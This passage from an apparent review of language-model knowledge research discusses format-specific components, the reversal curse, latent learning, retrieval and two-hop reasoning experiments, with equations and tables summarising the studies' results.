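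If this is right, it weakens the behavioural evidence against a single store. A shared store might hold each fact with a certain strength, and some formats might need a stronger trace than others. The model would then learn to use a fact in easy formats before hard ones, and it would miss many deadlines without having a separate store for any format. Failures on facts that the model could already generate are more telling. These were rarer, but facts that it could complete still missed the deadline in 6 to 38 percent of cases.

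A further analysis allows for some formats being harder than others. It splits the log-probability of the right answer into several parts:

log *p* = μ + α*f* + β*t* + γ*ft* + ε.

Here μ is the overall average, α*f* is how well the model knows fact *f*, β*t* is how easy format *t* is, and ε covers differences between wordings. The interaction term, γ*ft*, is how much better or worse the model does on fact *f* in format *t* than the other terms predict. It should be zero if the model has a single store of facts and each format has a fixed difficulty. Elhelo and colleagues found a clear interaction at every checkpoint. It explained 4 percent of the variance early in pretraining and 23 percent in the finished model, where the fact explained 35 percent, the format 3 percent and the wording 39 percent.

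This result depends on the scale of measurement, though. Suppose a harder format divides the odds of a right answer by the same number for every fact. The chance of a right answer could then fall from 95 percent to 50 percent for a well-known fact and from 50 percent to 5 percent for a less familiar one. In log-probability, the first drop is 0.64 and the second is 2.30, so the analysis would show an interaction even if both facts came from one store. Some of the 23 percent may have arisen this way. Rewording a question within one format also had a larger effect than the interaction between fact and format.

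### Finding the components behind one answer

Behaviour alone doesn't settle this, so Elhelo and colleagues also searched inside models for components that support one fact in one format. They looked at attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and neurons, which respond to a pattern in the hidden state at one position and add to that state.

The search adapts a method from Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*. They looked for small parts of GPT-2 models whose removal would suppress a group of related facts, such as facts about fruit, and leave the rest of the model's knowledge and its general command of language intact. Elhelo and colleagues narrowed the target to a single fact in a single format, such as Brazil's official language in open questions. They give every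 component an on-off switch and train the switches while the model's weights stay fixed. The trained set of switches is called a *mask*. Training minimises

L = L(necessary) + L(sufficient) + L(specific) + β L(sparse),

where β sets how strongly the last term counts. That term favours masks that select few components, and the others express three requirements:

- The components are necessary if setting them to zero brings the model's score on the target down to chance. In the choosing formats, the wrong options must also become more likely, so that the model picks a wrong answer instead of losing the ability to choose.
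- They are sufficient if they can restore the answer when the question no longer identifies the country. The researchers replace "Brazil" with a placeholder such as "xx" and copy in the components' activity from a normal run. The model should then answer "Portuguese" again.
- They are specific if neither of these interventions affects the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format.

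The researchers then tested each mask on wordings held out of its training. They dropped the completion format, which doesn't suit chat models, and added some two-step questions. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing the selected components lowered accuracy on the target by 29 to 89 percent, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8 percent. Copying the components into the altered question recovered 69 to 100 percent of the lost accuracy.

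The same pattern appeared for the other relations and in three more models. In the largest, Gemma-2-27B, removing the components lowered accuracy on the target by 10 to 93 percent and changed it by at most 2 percent elsewhere. The one clear overlap in that model was for official languages, where copying in the components found for filling in the blank also recovered 45 percent of the lost accuracy on open questions.

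The formats that involve choosing an answer were harder to isolate than those that involve generating one. Elhelo and colleagues scored each mask from 0 to 1, where 0 means that removing its components eliminated the target and affected nothing else. The average was 0.11 for the generating formats and 0.21 for the choosing formats, with true-or-false questions the highest at 0.25. A high score can reflect side effects, incomplete removal of the target, or both.

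### Separate stores or shared parts

The masks may be specific only because the researchers trained them to be, since a search over hundreds of thousands of neurons may find a set that meets almost any requirement. Elhelo and colleagues reply that the masks also work on wordings and other facts not used in training, which makes it unlikely that they merely fit the training questions. But the test checked for damage to the same other formats that each mask had been trained to leave unharmed. The result therefore shows that format-specific components exist, but not that the model's knowledge is mainly divided by format.

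Knowledge of a fact might be divided more finely than by question format. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, looked for the neurons behind different wordings of the same fill-in question. In Llama-3-8B, for 77 percent of facts, the neurons differed so much between wordings that the researchers attributed them to the query rather than to the fact. For those facts, erasing the neurons found with one wording had little effect on the others. The masks of Elhelo and colleagues do carry over between wordings, but the researchers trained each mask on five wordings at once. One could use the same search to look for components that matter for two of those wordings but not for the other three. If these were as easy to find as components specific to a format, there would be no reason to treat format as a special division.

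In the main experiment, the masks for different formats could not overlap, because each search excluded the components that earlier searches had selected for the same fact. Elhelo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without this rule. The masks still shared only about 5 percent of their neurons, compared with 0.4 percent for random sets from the same layers. This may not show that the formats rely on separate neurons, because low overlap is common in searches of this kind. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, repeatedly searched a small model for the connections behind a single task, varying only the settings of the analysis. The median pair of results shared 4 percent of their connections. Interpreting the 5 percent would require knowing how much two masks for the same fact in the same format overlap.

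Better evidence comes from what the components do. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes "phantom specialization", in which different-looking sets of components are interchangeable. The sets that Elhelo and colleagues selected with masks mostly aren't interchangeable, because removing one harms its own format and copying one in restores little in the others. The harm from removal also rules out the simplest kind of redundancy. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reports that some neurons back each other up, so that a model can name Dodoma as Tanzania's capital as long as any one of them is active. Removing one of these neurons would therefore change nothing. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how many sets of components a model has for each fact, within a format or across formats.

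They also consider whether each format uses its own machinery to read from one shared store of facts. If so, removing a format's machinery should damage answers about every fact in that format, and removing a stored fact should damage answers about it in every format. They observed neither, and conclude that the components they found depend on both the fact and the format.

However, components can pass all these tests and still be partly shared. Suppose two neurons both push the model towards "Portuguese", and it answers correctly if their contributions total at least 3. In open questions, the first neuron contributes 3 and the second 1. In multiple choice, the first contributes 1 and the second 3. If we remove the first neuron, the model fails the open question, with only 1 left, but still passes multiple choice, with 3 left. Copying in the first neuron alone restores the correct answer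 to the open question but not to the multiple-choice one. The first neuron is therefore necessary, sufficient and specific for open questions, although both neurons contribute to the answer in both formats. Such sharing would fit the conclusion that storage depends at least in part on format, but not the stronger picture, which Elhelo and colleagues also offer, of a separate knowledge base for each task.

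The search also can't select components that every format needs, because removing them would violate the specificity requirement. Such components may well exist. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found single neurons in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B that respond to one particular person or place, even when the name is misspelled or translated. Suppressing the neuron for Barack Obama reduced the model's recall of facts about him to about 12 percent of its normal level and hardly affected facts about Donald Trump. For 131 of 200 well-known names, suppressing one neuron had a similarly selective effect. The effects were weaker in other model families, and the tests of recall all used one question-and-answer format. A model might therefore identify Brazil with shared components and then use partly different ones to name the country's language in each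 format.

Finally, the masks cover only well-known facts. Elhelo and colleagues had to choose facts that the model got right at least 75 or 85 percent of the time in every format, since otherwise there would have been nothing to remove. They defend their focus on facts that link two things by a relation, saying that these make up much of knowledge and are what people have in mind when they compare a model to a knowledge base, but this does not address the restriction to well-known facts. The first half of the study examines facts that are late or missing in some formats, while the second half uses different models and facts that are available in every format. The second half shows that formats can rely on different components, but not that this is why a model fails to use a fact in another format. In the capitals experiment of Jang and colleagues, changing the context state was enough to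 retrieve a fact that the model had seemed to lack in the new format.

If formats do rely on different components, an edit made through one format may leave the old fact intact in another.

### Reasoning as another route to the fact

A model that can't produce a fact in one format may still produce it if it reasons in writing first. To test this, Elhelo and colleagues removed the components for one fact in one format, then asked the question twice, once for an immediate answer and once with step-by-step reasoning. For landmarks and their countries in Gemma-2-9B, the removal lowered accuracy by 20 to 72 percent when the model answered immediately, but only by 12 to 30 percent when it reasoned first. They then removed the components for the same fact in a different format, choosing for each fact the format where removal did the most harm. This lowered accuracy by at most 8 percent for immediate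 answers and by 11 to 31 percent for answers after reasoning.

Elhelo and colleagues conclude that reasoning draws on components from several formats. A simple explanation would be that the model answers a multiple-choice question by first writing out the fact as a statement. The first result supports this well. The second is less certain, because damage has more chances to cause an error when the model writes up to 200 tokens. Choosing the most harmful removal for each fact also exaggerates the losses for whichever kind of answer varies more. Removing the same number of random components would show how much of the loss is unrelated to format.

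Other work from 2026 shows that reasoning also helps undamaged models recall facts, even when the question needs no intermediate steps. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues described in the previous section, reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for facts from little-read Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for facts from popular ones.

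Calderon and colleagues asked each question eight times and found that models trained to reason were more consistently right when they reasoned. Reasoning would not have this effect if it only made answers more varied, so that some turned out right by luck. Google's Gemma 3 models, which were not trained to reason and were only told to think step by step, got more questions right at least once but fewer right all eight times. Elhelo and colleagues used this kind of prompted reasoning with Gemma 2 and OLMo-2, so their result may not apply to models trained to reason.

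In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which part of reasoning helps. They used models whose reasoning can be switched on and off and sampled up to 100 answers to each question. On a set of difficult factual questions, reasoning nearly doubled the share that Qwen3-32B answered correctly at least once, so it brought out answers that the model almost never gave without it.

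One experiment replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler contains no facts, yet accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on the difficult questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on a simpler set. Real reasoning scored 27.9 and 56.9 percent on nearly the same questions, so filler accounted for most of the gain on a single attempt. Writing the sentence only once helped less, which suggests that the model was using the extra tokens for computation. But on the difficult questions, performance declined once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens, and over many attempts no amount of filler matched real reasoning.

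The rest of the benefit seems to come from related facts that the model recalls while reasoning. Gemini first gave a wrong answer when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, but answered correctly after listing the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues extracted such facts from the reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. The model then did considerably better than when given filler text of the same length.

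A change of format doesn't easily explain the filler result, since "Let me think." doesn't restate the fact in any form. But the two studies examine different problems, because Gekhman and colleagues asked undamaged models for obscure facts, whereas Elhelo and colleagues removed components that supported familiar ones. The Elhelo experiment could be repeated with filler in place of reasoning. If filler restored the lost answers as effectively as reasoning does, the recovery could not be due to writing the fact in another format.

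Recalling facts before answering also carries a risk, because some of them may be false. On the simpler questions, Gekhman and colleagues found that 71.1 percent of answers were right when every checked fact in the reasoning was true, but only 32.2 percent when at least one was false. Much of this difference arises because harder questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when they compared attempts at the same question.

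Training can make this use of reasoning more effective. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions from 45.2 to 60.1 percent. They then trained the model on other trivia questions, rewarding correct answers regardless of the reasoning that preceded them. Accuracy rose to 70.0 percent on the test questions and by 4.2 points on a separate set drawn from Google searches. The reasoning grew only slightly longer and didn't look clearly better. On many of the questions it newly got right, the trained model simply stated the answer earlier.

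## Reversed facts, code tables and mazes: information learned but not used

None of the six formats in the previous section gave the model a capital and asked for the country. In 2023, language models failed completely at reversed questions like this, a failure known as the reversal curse.

### Facts learned in one order

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned models on short sentences about invented celebrities. Some sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each group had 30 facts, and each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed.

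The largest model was OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. When it had learned a fact with the description first, it named the person from the description 96.7 percent of the time. When it had learned the name first, it gave the description from the name only 50.0 percent of the time, partly because a long description is harder to reproduce exactly. When the question reversed the order of the training sentence, accuracy was 0.1 percent or less. Given the description of Daphne Barrington's film, the model assigned her name no higher probability than a random name from the same data, so the sentence had not taught it even a weak association in that direction.

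Larger models did no better, nor did models trained with other settings, on a much larger dataset, or on facts written as questions and answers. The reversal curse also affected instructions. After training on instructions of the form "Answer this question with this answer", Meta's Llama-1 models responded correctly more than 80 percent of the time, but the rate was less than 7 percent when the answer came before the question in the instruction. Yet models could easily reverse a sentence when it was in their input.

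To test for the same effect with real facts, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79 percent of the time. This produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave GPT-4 the parent's name and asked for the child, it was right at least once in ten attempts for only 33 percent of the pairs. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. This comparison is less clean than the one with invented celebrities, because it included only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its training text mentions the parent first. GPT-4 may also have learned to avoid questions about private individuals, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Llama-1 models with no such training were also much better at naming parents than children.

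Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure independently, within days, in the models they had trained on invented biographies. People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards, but Berglund and colleagues knew of no case in which human recall disappears entirely when the order changes.

### Why the second direction is missing

A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so the sentence "A is B" trains it to predict B after A but not A after B. Berglund and colleagues suggested that training changes the model's representation of A so that it leads to B, without changing its representation of B to lead to A. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also traces the reversal curse to this one-directional training signal.

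If so, models trained with a different objective should be less affected. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which is trained to fill gaps using the text on both sides, named about 80 percent of invented people from their descriptions after training on text that gave the names first. Llama scored 0 percent, but fine-tuning it with some of this two-sided training raised its accuracy by about 70 points.

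Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, worked out which part of such training matters. They fine-tuned models to restore hidden words in sentences about invented celebrities, then tested them on facts they had seen in only one order. The older model BERT-large reached 86.4 percent on reversed questions and Google's Gemma 3 4B reached 45.0 percent, while ordinary fine-tuning left Gemma near zero. But accuracy fell to 0 percent when the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asked for. The model evidently has to practise predicting A from B during training, because seeing the words on both sides of a gap is not enough.

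This suggests that the model learns the fact twice, once in each direction. To test that, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the hidden states from which a model produces B after A and A after B. The two states were far apart. In Gemma, a linear classifier given the difference between two states could not tell whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from two unrelated facts. They conclude that the model probably stores two separate entries. The evidence is suggestive, though they acknowledge that their test could miss a nonlinear link. The two states also have to produce different names, so they might differ even if the model computed both from one shared store.

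### Remedies for the curse

The most direct remedy is to train on text written backwards. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text in both normal and reversed order, so that "Cruise was born on July 3, 1962" also appeared as "1962, 3 July on born was Cruise". In a test with strings of code words for names, reversing the text word by word gave 95.8 percent accuracy on reversed questions for two-word names but only 2.0 percent for five-word names. Keeping each name whole gave 100 percent for both. Ordinary training gave zero, although half of the pairs had appeared in both directions.

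When a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model learned about invented celebrities in this way, its accuracy at naming them from their descriptions rose from 0 to 99.0 percent. The benefit for real facts was much smaller. When given a parent's name, a 1.4-billion-parameter model pretrained partly on reversed text correctly named the celebrity child on the first attempt 3.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 percent for an ordinary model trained for as long.

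After training on reversed text, a model could give a person's full name from all six facts in the biography 99.0 percent of the time, but never from the date of birth alone. In a reversed biography, the name comes after all the other facts, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together. In the earlier biography experiments, the model failed to link Anya's employer to her name for the same reason.

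In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) improved a model's answers to reversed questions without training it on reversed facts. They added sentences that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to training data that included "Alice's husband is Bob". A one-billion-parameter model then answered about half of the reversed questions correctly, instead of almost none.

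Their explanation concerns a model with a single layer, which scores each possible answer by looking up weights for the words in the question. Here is a simplified version of the weights for one couple:

| | "Alice" in the question | "Bob" in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Score for answering "Alice" | 1 | *x* |
| Score for answering "Bob" | 1 | 1 |

Training on the sentence about Alice's husband makes the lower left entry large, and training on the identity sentences makes the two diagonal entries large. The training sentences don't determine *x*, but it must be large for the model to answer correctly about Bob's wife. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, tends to find tables with a small nuclear norm, a measure that is lower when the rows resemble each other. For this table the norm is smallest when *x* = 1, so the model learns the reversed association without any example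 of it. Ma and colleagues prove a version of this for many couples, and that without the identity sentences Alice would score no higher than any other wife. Their proofs assume that the model already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", which they argue idealises something models learn in pretraining.

Detkov and Thomson (2026) took a more general approach in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, building artificial worlds of 1,024 states in which a move L leads from each state to another and a move R leads back. For a tenth of the states, they left the result of one move out of the training data, although it followed from the result of the other. They trained small models on two-step paths and tested them on the missing single steps. Models that saw the intermediate state of each path learned every step in the training data but almost none of the missing ones, even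 with wider networks and longer training. When the researchers hid the intermediate state, models of the same kind got at least 93 percent of the missing steps right.

A linear model shows why this can work. Let **x**ₛ be the vector for state *s*, and let **M**_L and **M**_R be the matrices the model applies for the two moves. With the intermediate state hidden, the model has to start its second move from its own result for the first, which encourages it to make **M**_L**x**ₜ equal to **x**ₛ whenever L leads from *t* to *s*. Paths that go out by L and back by R then require

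**M**_R**M**_L**x**ᵤ = **x**ᵤ

for many starting states *u*, and with enough of them **M**_R**M**_L must be the identity matrix. The missing step follows, because **M**_R**x**ₛ = **M**_R**M**_L**x**ₜ = **x**ₜ. If the intermediate state is in the input, the model can fit each move separately and nothing ties the two matrices together.

Detkov and Thomson also fine-tuned language models on real family and succession data with the names changed. Replacing sentences that named everyone with sentences that skipped the intermediate person ("Dana's parent's parent is Vera") raised accuracy on reversed relations such as successor and predecessor from about 1 percent to 45 percent. But the shortened sentences did not help with parents and children, the relation in the GPT-4 test. A parent in these data has 2.5 children on average, so going from a child to the parent and back down may lead to a sibling.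 In an artificial family tree, accuracy was 99 percent when every parent had one child, 63 percent when a tenth of them had a second, and at most 3 percent when three quarters or more did.

### How much of the curse remains

The gap in large models has become much smaller since the experiments on GPT-3 and GPT-4. Calderon and colleagues compared recall in the two directions for facts that a model had demonstrably encoded. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of them in the order of the original text and 74 percent in reverse. Reasoning reduced the difference from nine points to two. As with Plato and Aristotle, though, many of these facts probably appear in both orders in the training text. In the 2026 Gemma experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on facts in one order still produced the reversal curse.

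The gap vanished when the questions were multiple choice. For nine of the 13 models, reversed questions were easier than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. A simpler explanation is that multiple choice may turn a reversed question back into a direct one. In one of their examples, the model has to identify the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If "Oasis" is among the options, the model can start from that name and recall the club, which is the direction it already knows. Reasoning could help in a similar way, since a model can list several bands and check each one.

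### Latent learning

Lampinen and colleagues see the reversal curse as one case of a broader failure. They call the missing ability *latent learning*, which means learning something that the present task doesn't require but a later one might. The idea goes back to a 1929 experiment in which Hugh Blodgett let hungry rats run through a maze for several days without finding food at the end. Once he put food there, their errors fell sharply, almost to the level of rats that had received food from the start. They had evidently learned much of the layout before they had any reason to use it.

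Edward Tolman discussed the idea in a well-known 1948 article. In related experiments, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they ran past. When the experimenters later put them back in the maze hungry or thirsty, the rats went straight to the right place.

Lampinen and colleagues claim that neural networks usually lack this ability. In their account, a network stores information in its weights in a form suited to its training task, and later uses it only if the new task calls for it directly or through an association. Their language models learned to predict every token in the training text, and their maze agents had to reconstruct what they saw, so both learned the information, but they could not use it for another purpose.

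### One entry in a codebook

The clearest of their tests uses 4,096 invented codebooks, each of which assigns an output symbol to each of the same 40 input symbols. Some training documents define a codebook by giving its number and complete list of pairs. Others give the number, a message and the encoded message, and a third type contains all of these. For some codebooks, the researchers left certain symbols out of every message, so the model saw the pairs for those symbols only in definitions.

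Suppose codebook 17 turns *k* into *93*, and *k* is one of the symbols that never appeared in a message for this codebook. The model can then do everything that encoding *k* seems to require:

| Task | Codebook 17's definition in the input? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recite the definition, including *k* → *93* | No | Correct |
| Encode a message made of symbols it has practised | No | Correct |
| Encode a message containing *k* | Yes | Correct |
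| Encode a message containing *k* | No | Almost always wrong |

These are the four findings that show knowledge is task-bound. The weights that let the model write *93* after *k* in a list don't let it do so when *k* occurs in a message.

This rules out one explanation of the reversal curse, that left-to-right training presents a fact in only one direction. Here *k* comes before *93* in the definition, and the model also has to go from *k* to *93* in the message, so only the task has changed.

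### Reversals, categories and mazes

The second test is a larger version of the reversal experiment. The researchers invented 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an opposite, such as "fiercer than" and "meeker than". The model trained on all 20,000 facts in the forward direction and on the reverse of 19,800 of them. The researchers tested it on the remaining 200 reversals. In an eighth of the training documents, a fact and its reverse appeared together, so the model had many chances to learn which relations were opposites. It could reverse a new fact given in its input, but it got almost none of the 200 right from memory. It had apparently memorised each of the 19,800 reversals separately.

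Another test uses more natural text about 1,100 entities arranged in categories, with questions that offer 64 options. Some questions reverse a statement, and others need a simple deduction, such as working out an animal's property from its category. The earlier example of winged birds comes from this test, in which a model could find the answer through associations.

Lampinen and colleagues suspect that associations also explain some apparent successes of out-of-context reasoning. In one earlier experiment, a model learned from separate documents that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to respond as Latent's AI, the model answered in German. It could have deduced this, but a chain of associations from Latent to Pangolin to German would produce the same result. The codebooks don't provide such a chain, because the same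 symbol has a different code in each book.

The mazes come closest to the original experiments with rats. Each has small rooms connected by doors and contains 20 objects. During training, the agent has to find 15 of them from various starting points, seeing only the five-by-five square of cells around it. The other five are never goals in that maze, though the agent often passes them and has to find objects of the same kind in other mazes. Some agents learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the goal, and others learned by imitating the shortest routes.

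Both kinds of agent were good at reaching the 15 practised objects from new starting points and much worse at reaching the other five. Their scores on those five were higher than on the text-based tests, but an agent can sometimes find an object by wandering around. The comparison with rats is also limited, because the agents had practised reaching other goals in the same maze, while Blodgett's rats at first found no reward.

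### Putting the training episode back into the input

All these models could do the task when the information was in their input, so Lampinen and colleagues gave them access to their past training documents. They based this on *episodic memory*, the memory of particular experiences. In animals, episodic memory depends on a brain region called the hippocampus, and damage there impairs some forms of latent learning but not others.

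During both training and testing, the researchers added earlier documents to the input for each question or maze. At least one document was relevant, and most of the tests also included irrelevant ones. For *k*, the relevant document would be the definition of codebook 17, and for a reversed fact it would be the forward statement. With these documents, the model did very well on the unpractised codebook entries and the 200 reversals. Neither adding only irrelevant documents nor training an ordinary model on much larger batches of text produced this improvement, so the benefit came from the content of the retrieved documents.

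As well as retrieval, the model needed practice at using one part of its input to complete another. In the reversal data, documents that contained both a fact and its reverse provided this practice. When the researchers removed them, the model with retrieval got only about 12 percent of the held-out reversals right. Without similar practice in the codebook data, it got about 6 percent of the unpractised entries right. The retrieved documents could have taught the same skill, but the model had little need to consult them during training if it could memorise the answers. The category data contain no clear examples of this kind of practice, which may be why retrieval helped less there.

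In the mazes, retrieval considerably raised success on the five unpractised objects, but success remained far below that on the practised ones. Success also depended on the agents' training. The reinforcement-learning agents needed episodes with several goals in the same maze, and they did much worse after training on 100 mazes than on 3,072. For the imitation agents, the researchers had to choose past routes that started at or near the agent's current position, which made the new task easier because the retrieved route could show much of the way.

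All these experiments used *oracle* retrieval, meaning that the researchers selected a document they knew to be relevant. The results therefore show what a model can do with the right document, but not whether it could find that document. Finding it would be easy for many of these questions. "Who taught Aristotle?" shares the name Aristotle with "Plato taught Aristotle", and an encoding task gives the number of its codebook. Retrieval is harder when nothing in the question resembles the useful document, or when many past episodes could be relevant. Retrieval also supplies the fact again in a form the model can read, so the knowledge in the weights remains as task-bound as before.

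### When the information is already in the input

The case for retrieval depends on models being able to use what is in their input flexibly. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested this with information that the input implies but doesn't state. They placed common words at random on a grid, for example:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
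| city | ink | toy |
| air | baby | zoo |
| wing | cat | jam |

The model received a long random walk across the grid, not the grid itself. In a walk such as "toy ink city air", each word is next to the previous one on the grid. The real grids had 16 or 25 words, and other versions arranged the words in a line and listed neighbouring pairs.

As the walk went on, the hidden states of four open models, with between 4 and 27 billion parameters, came to reflect the arrangement of the words. The researchers measured this partly with the correlation

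corr(‖**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ‖, *d*ᵢⱼ),

where **h**ᵢ and **h**ⱼ are the average hidden states for two words and *d*ᵢⱼ is the number of steps between them on the grid. A high correlation means that words far apart on the grid also have hidden states that are far apart.

The models could then reliably continue the walk with a neighbouring word when the walk was at the start of their own reply. But they often failed when the walk was in a user's message and they had to give the next word after a few formatting tokens, even though their hidden states during the walk reflected the grid equally well in both cases. Making the walk longer didn't help. However, continuing the walk correctly doesn't by itself show that a model is using a map, because it could find an earlier occurrence of the last word and repeat the word that followed it.

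A second task, which Lepori and colleagues call adaptive world modelling, makes this kind of copying less useful. After the walk, the model sees examples of a rule, such as "ink" leading to "cat" and "toy" leading to "jam", and has to apply it to "city". The rule is to move two rows down the grid, so the answer is "wing". "City" and "wing" are never next to each other in the walk, so the model has to use the layout of the grid to connect them.

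The open models did poorly on most versions. They reached about 40 percent accuracy on the 16-word grid, whether the rule moved one row or two. For one-row rules, that is barely better than the 33 percent they would get by picking any word that had appeared next to the given one. When the researchers listed every word's coordinates instead of showing a walk, accuracy was usually much higher, and above 75 percent for some models on the smaller grid. The models could therefore often work out the rule but had trouble applying it to a grid they knew only from a walk. The grid's layout was also less clear in the hidden states for the example words than it had been during the walk.

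Lepori and colleagues conclude that the models encode the grid but that this representation is largely inert, meaning it plays no causal role in the new task. Their evidence does not show whether the models ever had a map they could have used. If each word's hidden state includes some information from the words just before it, neighbouring words will have similar states, and the grid will appear in the distances between states even if the model does nothing else with it. The researchers did not intervene on the hidden states to see what would change.

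They also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were among the strongest models of 2025 and can reason in writing before they answer. Some of them did markedly better than the open models when the words were in a line, but accuracy collapsed on the grids. Both Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when given the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, but they could do this without knowing where each word belonged. Telling them the size of the grid and that the examples moved from one position to another improved their accuracy but did not make it perfect.

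Reasoning did not always help. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 reasoning tokens often lowered its accuracy, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with no reasoning, especially at naming the next word on a line. Lepori and colleagues speculate that without reasoning, Flash had to rely on its hidden states instead of a faulty written analysis.

These results limit the claim of Lampinen and colleagues without contradicting their main experiments. A retrieved codebook lists *93* as the code for *k*, and a retrieved sentence states who taught whom, so the model only has to read the information and apply it. The coordinates in the grid experiment worked the same way. A random walk contains the layout only implicitly, so the model has to piece the layout together before using it for something else. This may also partly explain why retrieval helped less in the mazes, where the agent received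 records of past routes instead of a map.

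## Memorised facts that fail in two-step questions

The codebook and reversal tests each required one stored fact, but a two-step question requires two, and the answer to the first step is the subject of the second. Suppose a model learns from one document that Russ is married to Hay, and from another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. To answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", it has to connect Russ to Hay and Hay to Showing, although the question never mentions Hay. Researchers call Hay the *bridge entity*.

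The questions about lucky subjects also took two steps, but the model had been trained to use each subject's score in thousands of questions about other people. Here it has learned each fact only as a separate statement.

### One invented fact or two

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 invented chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city. For 450 chains, the training data included the two-step question as well as the two facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings. The models recalled these facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them in a chain of thought, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer without one. Llama and Qwen assigned hardly more probability to the right city than to a city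 from another chain.

In a second experiment, only one of the two facts was invented. Llama 3 8B learned, for example, that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to name the creator of that language, which it knew from pretraining. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20 percent of the two-step questions without written reasoning. It could answer about 65 percent of the second steps when the question named the bridge entity (Scala, in this example), so it failed most of the questions for which it had both facts. Some answers were easy to guess. When Shi (2026) reran this test in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, the same model got 8 percent right before learning any of the invented facts and 17 percent afterwards.

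Either experiment alone would be misleading. The one with two invented facts suggests that models can't combine separately learned facts without writing out the steps, while the other shows that they sometimes can, and that a fact learned in fine-tuning can still be combined with other things the model knows. Balesni and colleagues wanted to know whether models have to write down their reasoning, because people could then monitor it. Together, the results show that models don't always have to.

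They suspect that the model fails because the bridge entity has two roles. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns about Russ's marriage, but reads "Hay" as an input when it learns about Hay's birthplace. A two-step question requires it to use its internal result for the marriage as the input for the birthplace, and that result may differ in form from the input it learned to read. They did not explain why a known second fact makes this easier.

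### Biomedical and academic facts

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, measured the failure with real but obscure facts from a biomedical and an academic database. They turned the facts into questions and answers, and fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on them. They used two kinds of test question:

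| Task | Facts in training | Test question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaining | The gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo. The drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. | Which drug targets the genes or proteins that are expressed in embryo? | Mecasermin |
| Intersection | The protein ALB carries the drug acitretin. ALB carries the drug propiolactone. Acitretin can cause tinnitus. | What gene or protein is a carrier for both drugs? | ALB |

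The fact about tinnitus is a distractor.

Before fine-tuning, each model was tested on 1,000 of the single-fact questions to check that the facts were new. The models correctly answered 3.8 to 4.9 percent of the biomedical questions and 5.0 to 6.0 percent of the academic ones, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

Dai and colleagues describe the failure with two measures. The accuracy gap is

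Δ*A* = *A*(recall) − *A*(use),

where *A*(recall) is accuracy on the trained facts at the end of training and *A*(use) is accuracy on the test questions. The time lag is

Δ*T* = *T*(use) − *T*(recall).

Here *T*(recall) is the first epoch, or pass through the training data, at which the model recalls the facts. *T*(use) is the first epoch from which it answers the test question correctly ten times in a row. The lag excludes questions that the model never learns to answer, so it can be short even when the accuracy gap is large.

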